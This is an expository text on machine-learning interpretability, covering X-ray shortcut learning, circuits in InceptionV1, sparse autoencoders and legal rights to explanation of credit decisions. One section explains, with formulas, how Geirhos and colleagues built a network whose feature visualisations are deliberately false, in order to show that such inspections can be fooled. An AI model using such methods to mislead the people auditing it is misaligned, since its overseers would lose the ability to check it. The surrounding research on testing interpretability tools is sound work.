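### Krishnan's case against interpretability as a goal

If explanations are this unreliable, one could test the network instead. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether machine learning has an important black-box problem. She first argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. It roughly means "understandable", but what is understood could be a prediction, the process that produced it or the reasons that justify it. Without an agreed meaning, nobody can say whether a technical property, such as having few coefficients, makes a model interpretable.

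Krishnan's second argument is that people usually want interpretability as a means to some other end, which they can often achieve without it. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes two of her examples. Doctors can be justified in believing a model's output because the model has proved reliable, even if they can't follow its calculation. People worried about discrimination can compare a model's outputs for different groups and correct a bias without knowing how the model works. Krishnan recommends discussing such aims directly wherever possible. Pedeferri (2021) quotes her, in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, as saying that her paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

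The X-ray study supports her in part. A test at another hospital showed that 0.931 was misleading, and nobody had to interpret the network's weights. But the test didn't show why the score dropped. Indiana had different patients and different labels, either of which could have lowered it. To find an explanation, the researchers trained more networks, varied the pneumonia rates and looked at the images. They traced the problem to the hospital without examining the weights.

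### What tests at other hospitals miss

The choice of test hospital matters a great deal. A developer who trained on NIH images and tested only in Indiana would have found no significant drop in performance, and would not have expected the drop at Mount Sinai.

Some shortcuts work at every hospital. Zech and colleagues mention pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many of the NIH images with this diagnosis show the tube, so a network may learn to detect tubes. Such a network would do well wherever doctors use chest tubes, but it could miss the condition in an emergency patient who has no tube yet. Similarly, a pneumonia network might give higher scores to any image from a portable scanner.

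The asthma pattern was probably a shortcut of this kind, since a test at any other hospital with the same treatment policy would only have confirmed it. Reading the rule revealed a problem that outside tests would have missed. Tests did reveal the X-ray shortcut, which would have been nearly impossible to find by reading the network.

Test results can also go out of date. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports on a network that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The network had an AUC of 0.76 on patients from roughly the first year of the pandemic, but 0.67 on a second group from the same institution, which included patients up to January 2022.

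A data set can contain a shortcut because of how it was assembled. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a network whose accuracy fell from 87.68 to 56.16 percent on a different data set. It warns that when images of sick and healthy people come from different places, systematic differences between the places can be mistaken for signs of disease, and it recommends suspicion of unrealistically high accuracy in internal tests.

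### Replies to Krishnan

Beisbart and Räz think Krishnan's conclusion is too hasty. Even if people want interpretability only as a means to other ends, it may serve many of them at once, as money does. In the X-ray study, for example, once people know that the network recognises hospitals, they know that its test score is inflated, that it may treat patients differently depending on where they were scanned, and that it needs checking before anyone uses it at a new site. Separate tests could establish each of these points, but somebody would have to think of every test.

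In his paper on linear models and trees, Räz answers the argument about meaning. He agrees that interpretability takes different forms, but thinks that each can be clear. He compares interpretability to mathematical proof, where different theorems need different methods, but mathematicians can usually tell whether a proof is acceptable. In the same way, people understand linear models and small trees differently, but in both cases one can say exactly what they understand.

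This reply is good for the models Räz discusses but weaker for the X-ray network. He accepts that for many models the right tools don't exist yet. Krishnan could therefore grant that "interpretable" is clear for a rule list and still ask what it means for a network with seven million parameters.

In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (2024), Räz proposes that researchers name both the part of machine learning they want to explain and the part that does the explaining. He also wants them to compare different models and data sets, not only different inputs. This makes it easier to say what the outside methods achieve. A saliency map explains one score by small changes to one image, while comparing the five training sets explains a network's general behaviour by a change in the data. The comparison could therefore expose a shortcut that no single map would have proved.

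Other critics of explainability, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, argue that a heatmap gives no good reason to believe it represents the network correctly. Checking it would require another tool, which would itself need checking, and so on without end. In his 2023 paper, Buijsman replies that heatmaps do correctly represent part of a model's behaviour. That claim is too general, given the results for guided backpropagation. But the randomisation tests suggest an answer to the regress, because they can expose a bad method without relying on a second explanation.

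In his 2026 paper, Buijsman argues that an accurate model is not enough. Doctors, judges and officials usually make the final decision, so results depend on whether they follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. He cites an experiment by Max Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 percent of the time on their own and 53.9 percent with help from a system that was right 86 percent of the time, because they mostly kept their first answer when the system gave a different one. In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's study of 181 recruiters, those given an 85 percent accurate system did worse than those given a 75 percent accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

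These findings show that a model's test score isn't enough to predict how well it will work in a hospital. They don't show that explanations would help, and in the apartment experiments people who could see the coefficients were, if anything, worse at catching a bad prediction. Buijsman concedes that current explanations are usually inadequate. He would still allow opaque models in high-risk work if people can explain the final decision without referring to the model. A radiologist could meet this condition by pointing to the signs of pneumonia in the image rather than to the network's score.

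In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that safety requires more than this. They say that explaining a system piece by piece, as much current work does, doesn't show people how the whole system works. They want researchers to look for the mechanisms inside the trained network.

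## InceptionV1: explaining a convolutional network from inside

Researchers at OpenAI began looking for mechanisms of this kind in 2018, in a convolutional network called InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. It sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images, with about 69 percent accuracy. It has 6.8 million parameters, roughly as many as the chest X-ray networks.

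In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) make three claims, which they call speculative: networks contain meaningful features that people can understand, the weights between these features form circuits that people can read, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. "Feature" here means a pattern inside the network, not one of its inputs, so "learned feature" is a clearer name. A learned feature is often the pattern that makes a single unit respond. A unit is one filter together with the grid of results it produces.

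### Ten units that respond to curves

Most of the evidence concerns ten units in a layer called 3b. Each responds to curves that face a particular direction and have a radius of about 60 pixels. The network was trained to classify images into categories such as dog breeds. No one trained it to find curves, and the curve units formed because they helped with classification.

Feature visualisation is one way to find out what a unit responds to. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's output. For the curve units, this always produces a picture of curves. The researchers also looked at the photographs that produced the strongest responses. For unit 379, many of these showed clocks, so the unit might have been a clock detector. The researchers ruled this out by testing it on drawings of bare curves, which also produced very strong responses. When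 they rotated an image, one curve unit's response faded and the next one's grew.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports a more demanding test of unit 379. Without seeing the unit's output, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images. When the output was high, the image nearly always showed a curve. But the unit's output is positive in only 11 percent of cases, and usually weak in those. Cammarata labelled many of the weak cases "unrelated". Weighted by output strength, clear and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of the total.

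Cammarata and colleagues think that much of the remainder consists of faint curves that the human eye had missed. This is plausible, but they found those curves using pictures made from the network's own weights, so the check is not independent of the network. They also found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the output by several standard deviations. "Curve detector" therefore describes well what makes the unit respond strongly, but it isn't enough to predict the exact output.

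### Reading the weights

The path from pixels to curves takes five layers. Units in the first layer respond to edges, much like the filter in the digit example. The second layer combines edge units so that an edge's exact position and which side of it is bright matter less. In the third layer, some units respond to longer lines and others to tiny curves. Layer 3a combines these into early curve units, and layer 3b combines the early curve units and lines into the full curve units.

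A grid of five by five weights connects each early curve unit to each full one. Here is an invented grid for two units that both respond to arches:

0 0 0 0 0  
0 2 2 2 0  
2 0 0 0 2  
0 −1 −1 −1 0  
0 0 0 0 0

The positive weights form an arch. Suppose the early unit gives 1 wherever it finds a small piece of arch and 0 elsewhere. A complete arch puts a 1 under each of the five positive weights, so the sum is 10. Half an arch covers three of them, so the sum is 6.

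Another early unit responds to bowls, which curve the opposite way, and the full unit's weights on it at the same five positions are −2. A bowl therefore gives −10, which the network sets to zero. A wavy line that looks like an arch at three of the positions and like a bowl at the other two gives 6 − 4 = 2. The full unit responds strongly only if all the pieces curve like an arch.

The real weights are less tidy, but Olah and colleagues found this pattern for every pair of early and full curve units. Units with similar orientations are connected by positive weights along the curve, and units with opposite orientations by negative ones. The pattern rotates with the unit's preferred direction, so understanding one curve unit explains most of how the other nine work.

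Each published grid simplifies the network by multiplying two successive sets of weights and leaving out the step between them that sets negative numbers to zero. The researchers also do not understand the role of many small weights. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) objects that concentrating on a few chosen weights ignores all the other connections into a unit. Its method removes weights automatically while preserving the unit's responses to a chosen set of images. For one unit that responds to arcs, the method kept different weights for arcs at different rotations but the same weights for arcs of different sizes.

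### Writing the weights by hand

Someone who understands a circuit should be able to build it. Olah and Cammarata therefore took an empty network and set its weights by hand, without any training, following their account of how edges become lines and lines become curves. Olah (2020), in the slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes a small Python program that filled in about 50,000 parameters for hundreds of units over five layers.

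In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested the hand-written units and the originals on the same drawn curves. The hand-written units gave approximately the same responses as the originals over a range of radii and orientations, but were less robust to changes in colour and texture.

Writing the units by hand is a much stricter test than asking whether an explanation sounds right, because a wrong account of the weights would probably have produced units that did not detect curves. The result shows that the method the researchers described is enough to detect drawn curves, but not that InceptionV1 does nothing else with the many small weights they left out. The comparison also did not measure how well the network would classify photographs with the hand-written units in place of its own.

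Researchers can also edit a circuit and check whether the network changes as expected. InceptionV1 has separate units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. Over three layers, the units for each direction have negative weights to the units for the other, and later units respond to heads facing either way. Olah reports that when the researchers removed a unit for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. An engineer who knew only the network's inputs and outputs would have had no reason to expect this error.

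### Units with several meanings

Many units have several unrelated meanings. Unit 55 in layer 4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation of this unit produces whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets rather than anything cats and cars have in common. Such units make circuits hard to read, because a single weight between two units with five meanings each represents 25 possible relations.

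Olah and colleagues found one place where such a mixture arises. A unit in layer 4c responds to cars, with positive weights for wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the car signal goes to several units that respond mainly to dogs, and there is no separate car unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it lets a network hold more learned features than it has units.

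In an invented example, one unit responds to dogs and cars, and another to cats and cars. If u1 and u2 are their outputs, a dog gives (1, 0), a cat gives (0, 1) and a car gives (1, 1). A later unit that computes max(0, u1 − u2) responds only to the dog, and one that computes max(0, u1 + u2 − 1) responds only to the car. The two units thus carry three learned features. The arrangement fails when a dog and a cat appear together, because they give (1, 1), the same as a car, but this causes few errors if they seldom do.

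To separate the meanings again, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that learns a kind of dictionary. It describes the outputs x of a whole layer as

x ≈ b + f1d1 + f2d2 + ... + fndn

Each d is a dictionary entry, a fixed combination of units, and each f measures how strongly that entry is present in the current image. The constant b is the same for every image. Training makes the sum match x closely while keeping most of the f's at zero, usually with a penalty on their total size like the one in the lasso. In the invented example, the dictionary could describe (1, 1) as one car or as a dog plus a cat. The f's add up to 1 for the car and 2 for the pair, so the penalty favours the car.

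*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) describes how Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to a small language model. They split a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 learned features, including separate ones for legal language, DNA sequences and Hebrew text. A human judge who did not know which was which rated the features much more interpretable than the units.

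Sparse autoencoders also work on InceptionV1. In its early layers, they have split some confusing units into clearer parts. They have also revealed curve features that no single unit represents, in addition to the ten curve units that researchers had studied for months. One weakness of the method is that the researcher chooses how many entries the dictionary has. A larger dictionary splits broad features into finer ones, so the result is not a unique list of the network's parts.

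### Testing people on single units

Olah and colleagues relied on their own judgment of whether they understood a unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether other people could understand units. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 online workers about 767 units in nine image networks. Each participant saw nine images that made a unit respond strongly and nine that made it respond weakly, then had to pick which of two new photographs made the unit respond more strongly.

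With photographs as examples, people were right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They did worse with feature visualisations in every network tested with both. The nine networks ranged from InceptionV1 to one with 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. None was easier to understand than InceptionV1, and the newest designs were somewhat harder.

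The 80 percent accuracy also overstates how well people understood the unit, because the two test photographs came from the extremes of its responses. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply, and with feature visualisations it was close to chance. Participants could apparently recognise the images a unit responds to most strongly but understood little about its ordinary behaviour. This is consistent with the curve study, where weak responses were hard to label.

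The participants were not specialists, and they judged single units without seeing any weights. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that single units can be understood on their own than against circuits or dictionaries. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives some reason for optimism about newer designs. A vision transformer has no sliding filters after its first step. It cuts the image into patches and learns how much each patch should influence the others. Even so, the paper found line detectors that combine into curve detectors, much as in InceptionV1. This supports the claim that different networks learn similar circuits, at least for simple shapes, but it doesn't show that people would now do better on the test by Zimmermann and colleagues.

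### Forged feature pictures

Feature visualisations resemble saliency maps in that they can look convincing without being correct. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a version of InceptionV1 whose pictures were deliberately false. Suppose that F is the output of a unit that responds to feathers and D that of a unit that responds to doughnuts. An added classifier gives E = 1 for a natural photograph and E = 0 for the artificial images that occur during feature visualisation. With k as a very large number, the forged unit A can work like this:

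B = max(0, D − kE)  
C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))  
A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0, A equals F, and the unit responds to feathers as before. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so C is 0, A equals D, and the program produces a picture of a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues did this for the whole last layer, and in one version made the pictures show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. With another method, they made the pictures for all 512 units in a layer of a different network nearly identical, without changing that network's accuracy.

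Few people would have reason to forge a network this way, although a company facing an audit might. The finding about ordinary networks is more important. If a picture for the category "cat" shows what the network finds in cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues found that the two activate largely different units. They also proved that feature visualisation can be guaranteed reliable only if the user already knows a lot about the network.

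The evidence for the curve units holds up fairly well against this criticism, since it includes photographs, drawings, the weights and the hand-written copy. But most units in InceptionV1 received far less attention, some only a few minutes. Cammarata and colleagues argue that a feature visualisation and a set of photographs together are usually strong evidence of what a unit does, but that looks overstated given the work of Zimmermann and Geirhos.

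### How much of a network anyone has explained

In his 2020 slides, Olah estimated that his group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units "quite well", including about 80 percent of those in the early layers. The hand-written network covered only a few hundred units, or a few percent of the total, all in the first five layers. The researchers had expected to spend a week on the ten curve units but spent months. Olah added that no one understood any non-trivial neural network.

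Later researchers have automated part of the work. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) start with one image and use a program to search the network ResNet50 for the circuits involved. The program finds them by scoring how sensitive one unit is to another. This is much faster than reading weights by hand, but a program can always return some set of connected units, so someone has to check that the set matters.

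*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) includes such a check for circuits in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The researchers disabled every learned feature outside a circuit, then restored those features step by step, starting with the most active. When they kept a random set of features of the same size instead of the circuit, performance stayed near its lowest level however much they restored. The other features therefore could not replace the circuit. But the circuit was not enough on its own either, since performance recovered only when they also restored features outside it.

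None of these projects explains a whole network. They cover more than the curve study did, but nobody has tested these newer circuits by rebuilding them by hand, as Olah and Cammarata did with the curve circuit.

### Explanatory optimism

All this work assumes that networks contain something understandable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this assumption explicit as the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It holds that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise, meaning those that also do well on new data. They present it as a conjecture and argue that the search for mechanisms is hopeless without it.

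Their argument for looking inside a network starts with regularities in the world. The position of a pendulum over time follows a short equation, so a person can store the equation instead of a long list of positions. Training data inherit such regularities. A network that predicts new cases well must have captured some of them, so it should contain a structure that is simpler than a list of all its answers. An explanation is faithful, in their sense, if its intermediate steps match the network's own, layer by layer. Someone who said that the two-pixel contrast network squares the difference and takes the root would get every output right, but the explanation would be unfaithful because the network uses none of those steps.

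The curve circuit is good evidence for the principle, because training produced an algorithm that people could describe, draw and rebuild. However, a structure can be compact without being understandable, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention that compressing a computer file doesn't make it easier to understand. They also accept that networks may memorise some answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* favours the search for mechanisms but warns that learned features may be too subtle or abstract for human concepts. One example may be the traces, found in most regions of a chest X-ray, that revealed which hospital it came from.

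Creel raises a more basic objection: a map of a network's parts will not help much when the parts are units, which are tiny, simple and numerous. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* replies that researchers can choose larger parts, such as circuits or dictionary entries. This worked for curves. But researchers publish the circuits they managed to understand, and curves were a promising choice because they lie close to the input and are easy to draw. Success with curves is weak evidence about the thousands of units in the later layers, so the approach could work for the first five layers of InceptionV1 and fail for the rest.

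### What an explanation is good for

Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging explanations by what they let people do. An insight is actionable if it leads someone to a decision outside interpretability research that they would not otherwise have made, such as changing the training data or refusing to use the model. Orgad and colleagues ask how precisely a paper describes the action and how well it tests whether the action helps. They also recommend comparing the result with simpler methods. Rewriting a language model's instructions or briefly training it further often changes its behaviour more effectively than intervening on its internal features.

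By this standard, the X-ray study achieved more than the curve circuit, although its researchers did not examine the model's weights. It gave hospitals a reason to distrust a test score and developers a reason to balance their data. The curve circuit has so far changed hardly any decisions about InceptionV1. Orgad and colleagues still consider such exploratory work necessary, and they expect knowledge of a model's internals to be most useful where testing from outside is not enough, for example in looking for hidden harmful behaviour. The older standard is still needed alongside theirs, because an intervention can work for reasons its inventors have misunderstood, and then it may fail on the next model.

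People can act on an explanation only if it uses concepts they have. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a radiologist, who needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant signs rather than know which pixels were active. The usual solution is to translate the network's features into familiar terms. In *Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem*, Ayonrinde (2025) suggests also using the model's internal features to teach people new concepts.

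*High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article on InceptionV1, describes fifteen units in layer 3a that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. Researchers had not expected such units, but their use is easy to understand. They help find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background, as in a portrait photograph. Orgad and colleagues cite a harder case, in which Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from a model and human players were able to learn them.

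Chess players can test a new concept by seeing whether it helps them play better moves. But a radiologist who learned to spot the traces of a hospital's image processing would understand the X-ray network better without getting better at recognising pneumonia.

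## A refused phone contract: what European law counts as an explanation

A person whom a model has judged uncreditworthy usually can't run the model at will, as researchers could with the X-ray networks and InceptionV1, and has to rely on what the company discloses. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how much a company has to tell such a person, and in what form.

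### Ten euros a month

The customer, known in the judgment as CK, wanted a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator refused because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people's credit, had automatically assessed her as insufficiently creditworthy. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which gives people a right to this information when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them.

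Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from having to disclose more. It had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the score was produced. The decision became final, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had complied, although it had told CK nothing new. CK then challenged the city's decision in court.

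The Vienna court that heard her challenge asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet should hand over. The expert listed the personal data behind the score (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data were treated the same. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this. She had good reason to check, because the score that the company had sent her showed very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment had cost her the contract.

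### Neither the formula nor every step

When the Vienna court referred the case, the Court of Justice first had to decide what "meaningful" information means in the GDPR. The Dutch text uses a word for "useful" and the Romanian text a word for "relevant", while the English and German words can mean both intelligible and valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then reasoned that people have a right to contest an automated decision and can't do so properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court concluded that Article 15 gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result.

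To meet this duty, a company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex the calculation, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Sending a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the calculation doesn't meet the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. For a credit profile like CK's, the Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

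This standard differs from Lipton's kinds of transparency. A small logistic regression with published coefficients is simulatable, but a company that sends someone only the formula may not have explained the decision in the legal sense. A printout of a neural network's full calculation, which Erasmus and colleagues would call an explanation, also falls short. For either model, one correct sentence about how different data would have changed the result may be enough. The Court's approach is closer to Zednik's, since it starts from what a particular person needs to know and why.

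It is less clear whether a very short formula could be enough. The judgment refers to a "complex" formula, while the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), applies the same conclusion to merely communicating an algorithm. A three-feature formula with a worked calculation and a plain sentence about each feature would seem to meet all the Court's requirements. The formula alone probably wouldn't, because even practitioners had so much trouble with logistic coefficients.

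The Court held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The applicant may therefore never see the weights. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exception.

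The Court also considered the good score that CK had received. If the real assessment was different, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it reached that result and why it differed from the one with equal weighting, even if it gives a clear account of another calculation.

### Changing the facts and leaving the model closed

In computer science, a counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have changed an outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone with an annual income of £30,000 who is denied a loan and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. In general, such an explanation lists the values that led to a score and other values that would have led to a different score if everything else had stayed the same.

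Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change next time. They argue that a company can do all three without explaining the model's internal logic. In 2017 they wrote that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to explanation, and they proposed that companies give counterfactuals anyway, even for favourable decisions. The Court has since recognised the right, and the kind of statement it suggested is close to a counterfactual.

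Wachter and colleagues took the idea from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition to say that q explains why someone believes p when they would not believe p if q were false. q doesn't have to be a good reason for the belief. A person might think somebody is trustworthy because she is a Capricorn, and that explanation would be correct even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty. Similarly, a counterfactual can correctly explain a model's score without any evidence about what makes people pay their bills.

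### A refusal with three features

Suppose a phone company uses this invented logistic regression to predict whether a customer will pay:

log-odds of paying = 0.8 + 0.4 × income + 0.1 × years at address − 1.0 × late bills

Income is in thousands of euros a month. The company accepts anyone whose probability of paying is at least 80 percent, which means log-odds of at least 1.39. An applicant earns €1,500 a month, has lived at her address for one year and has one late bill on record. Her log-odds are 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.1 − 1.0 = 0.5, a probability of 62 percent, so the company refuses her.

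One possible explanation is a list of the constant and the three coefficients. This describes the model completely but leaves out the cut-off and the data the company holds about her. If she doesn't know about the late bill, she will enter a zero for it, get 82 percent and still not know why the company refused her.

The other explanation is a single sentence: the company would have accepted her if it had no late bill on record. If she paid that bill on time, or it belonged to a previous tenant, she has a specific entry to dispute and knows that correcting it would change the result. She could have found the entry by using her separate right to see her personal data, but she would not have learned that it was decisive.

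Other changes would also have led to acceptance:

| Change, with everything else the same | Log-odds | Probability of paying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 62% |
| No late bill | 1.5 | 82% |
| Income of €3,750 instead of €1,500 | 1.4 | 80% |
| Ten years at the address instead of one | 1.4 | 80% |
| Income of €2,500 and six years at the address | 1.4 | 80% |

A company that has to give only one of these will probably choose the late bill, which sounds reasonable. The row about ten years at the address is more revealing because it shows that the company marks down people who have moved recently. The applicant might think this unfair to young people and newcomers, but she can't object if nobody tells her. Wachter and colleagues therefore think it is often better to give several different counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person can change. The Court's requirement that people understand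 which of their data the company used also suggests that one sentence about a late bill may not be enough.

Neither the whole table nor the coefficients show why the company chose these three features, why the cut-off is 80 percent, or whether the predictions are equally good for all groups of customers. A lawyer with a statistician to help would rather have the formula than the table, because anyone with the formula, the cut-off and the applicant's data can work out every row. The table also reveals part of the formula. An extra €2,250 a month has about the same effect as nine more years at the address, so a competitor could work out that €1,000 of monthly income counts for about as much as four years at the address.

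If the company used a neural network instead, it could still give the one-sentence explanation. It would run the network on the real data, run it again without the late bill, and report that the answer had changed. The applicant doesn't need the smallest change that reverses the network's answer, which Barceló and colleagues proved can be very hard to find.

But she would learn less from the sentence. In the logistic regression, the coefficient for income is positive, so if €3,750 is enough, any higher income is enough too. A network might accept her at €3,750 and refuse her at €4,000, much as the CORELS rule list switches back and forth with age. A correct counterfactual could then mislead her about the effect of a pay rise.

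### Specific reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to explain credit refusals. According to the official interpretation of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, a lender that denies credit must give the applicant the specific reasons or notice of the right to receive them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and they must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". This duty applies whether or not a person took part in the decision.

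A lender using the invented model might give "late bill" and "short time at current address" as its reasons. The applicant could contest either, but she would not learn how much would have had to change for her to be accepted. The lender also has to decide which reasons are the principal ones, and this can depend on whom it compares her with. Compared with a customer who earns €2,000 and has five years at the address and no late bills, she loses 0.2 for income, 0.4 for the address and 1.0 for the bill. Compared with one who earns €5,000 and has 21 years at the address and no late bills, she loses 1.4, 2.0 and 1.0, which makes the bill the least important reason.

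Guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says that lenders using AI often can't rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms (*CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials*, Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2023). Under the official interpretation, which a CFPB circular quotes, listing the key factors that lowered someone's credit score isn't enough either.

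Lenders must still give specific reasons for a refusal in late 2026. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April, but Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* does not list refusal notices among the three main areas of change. Under one of the changes, the CFPB now takes the view that the Act does not make lenders liable for disparate impact, which means harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral. An applicant who learned that her short time at the address had counted against her could therefore no longer expect the agency to treat disparate impact alone as a violation of the Act.

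### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a further right to explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it covers people affected by a decision that an organisation based on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

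Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could cover a decision that a bank employee makes after reading a score. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so someone in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR. According to an article from the research programme AlgoSoc, this may limit Article 86's practical effect.

The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, has higher hopes for it. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the standard in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment should apply to the AI Act too, and that an explanation should help people recognise violations such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. A counterfactual can't reveal such violations on its own, because the sentence about the late bill would be equally true of a carefully tested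 model and an untested one.

As of December 2026, it is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, gave 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. In July 2026 the EU changed the Act's timetable with a regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation postponed three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and similar uses, but it kept the Act's general starting date in August, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so formally it already applies.

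One of the postponed sections, however, contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. The Omnibus also largely exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030. Read literally, the exemption means a private bank could keep using its present credit model after December 2027 without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86, as long as it didn't change the design significantly. The GDPR has no such exemption for older models, so the bank would still have to explain its fully automated refusals.
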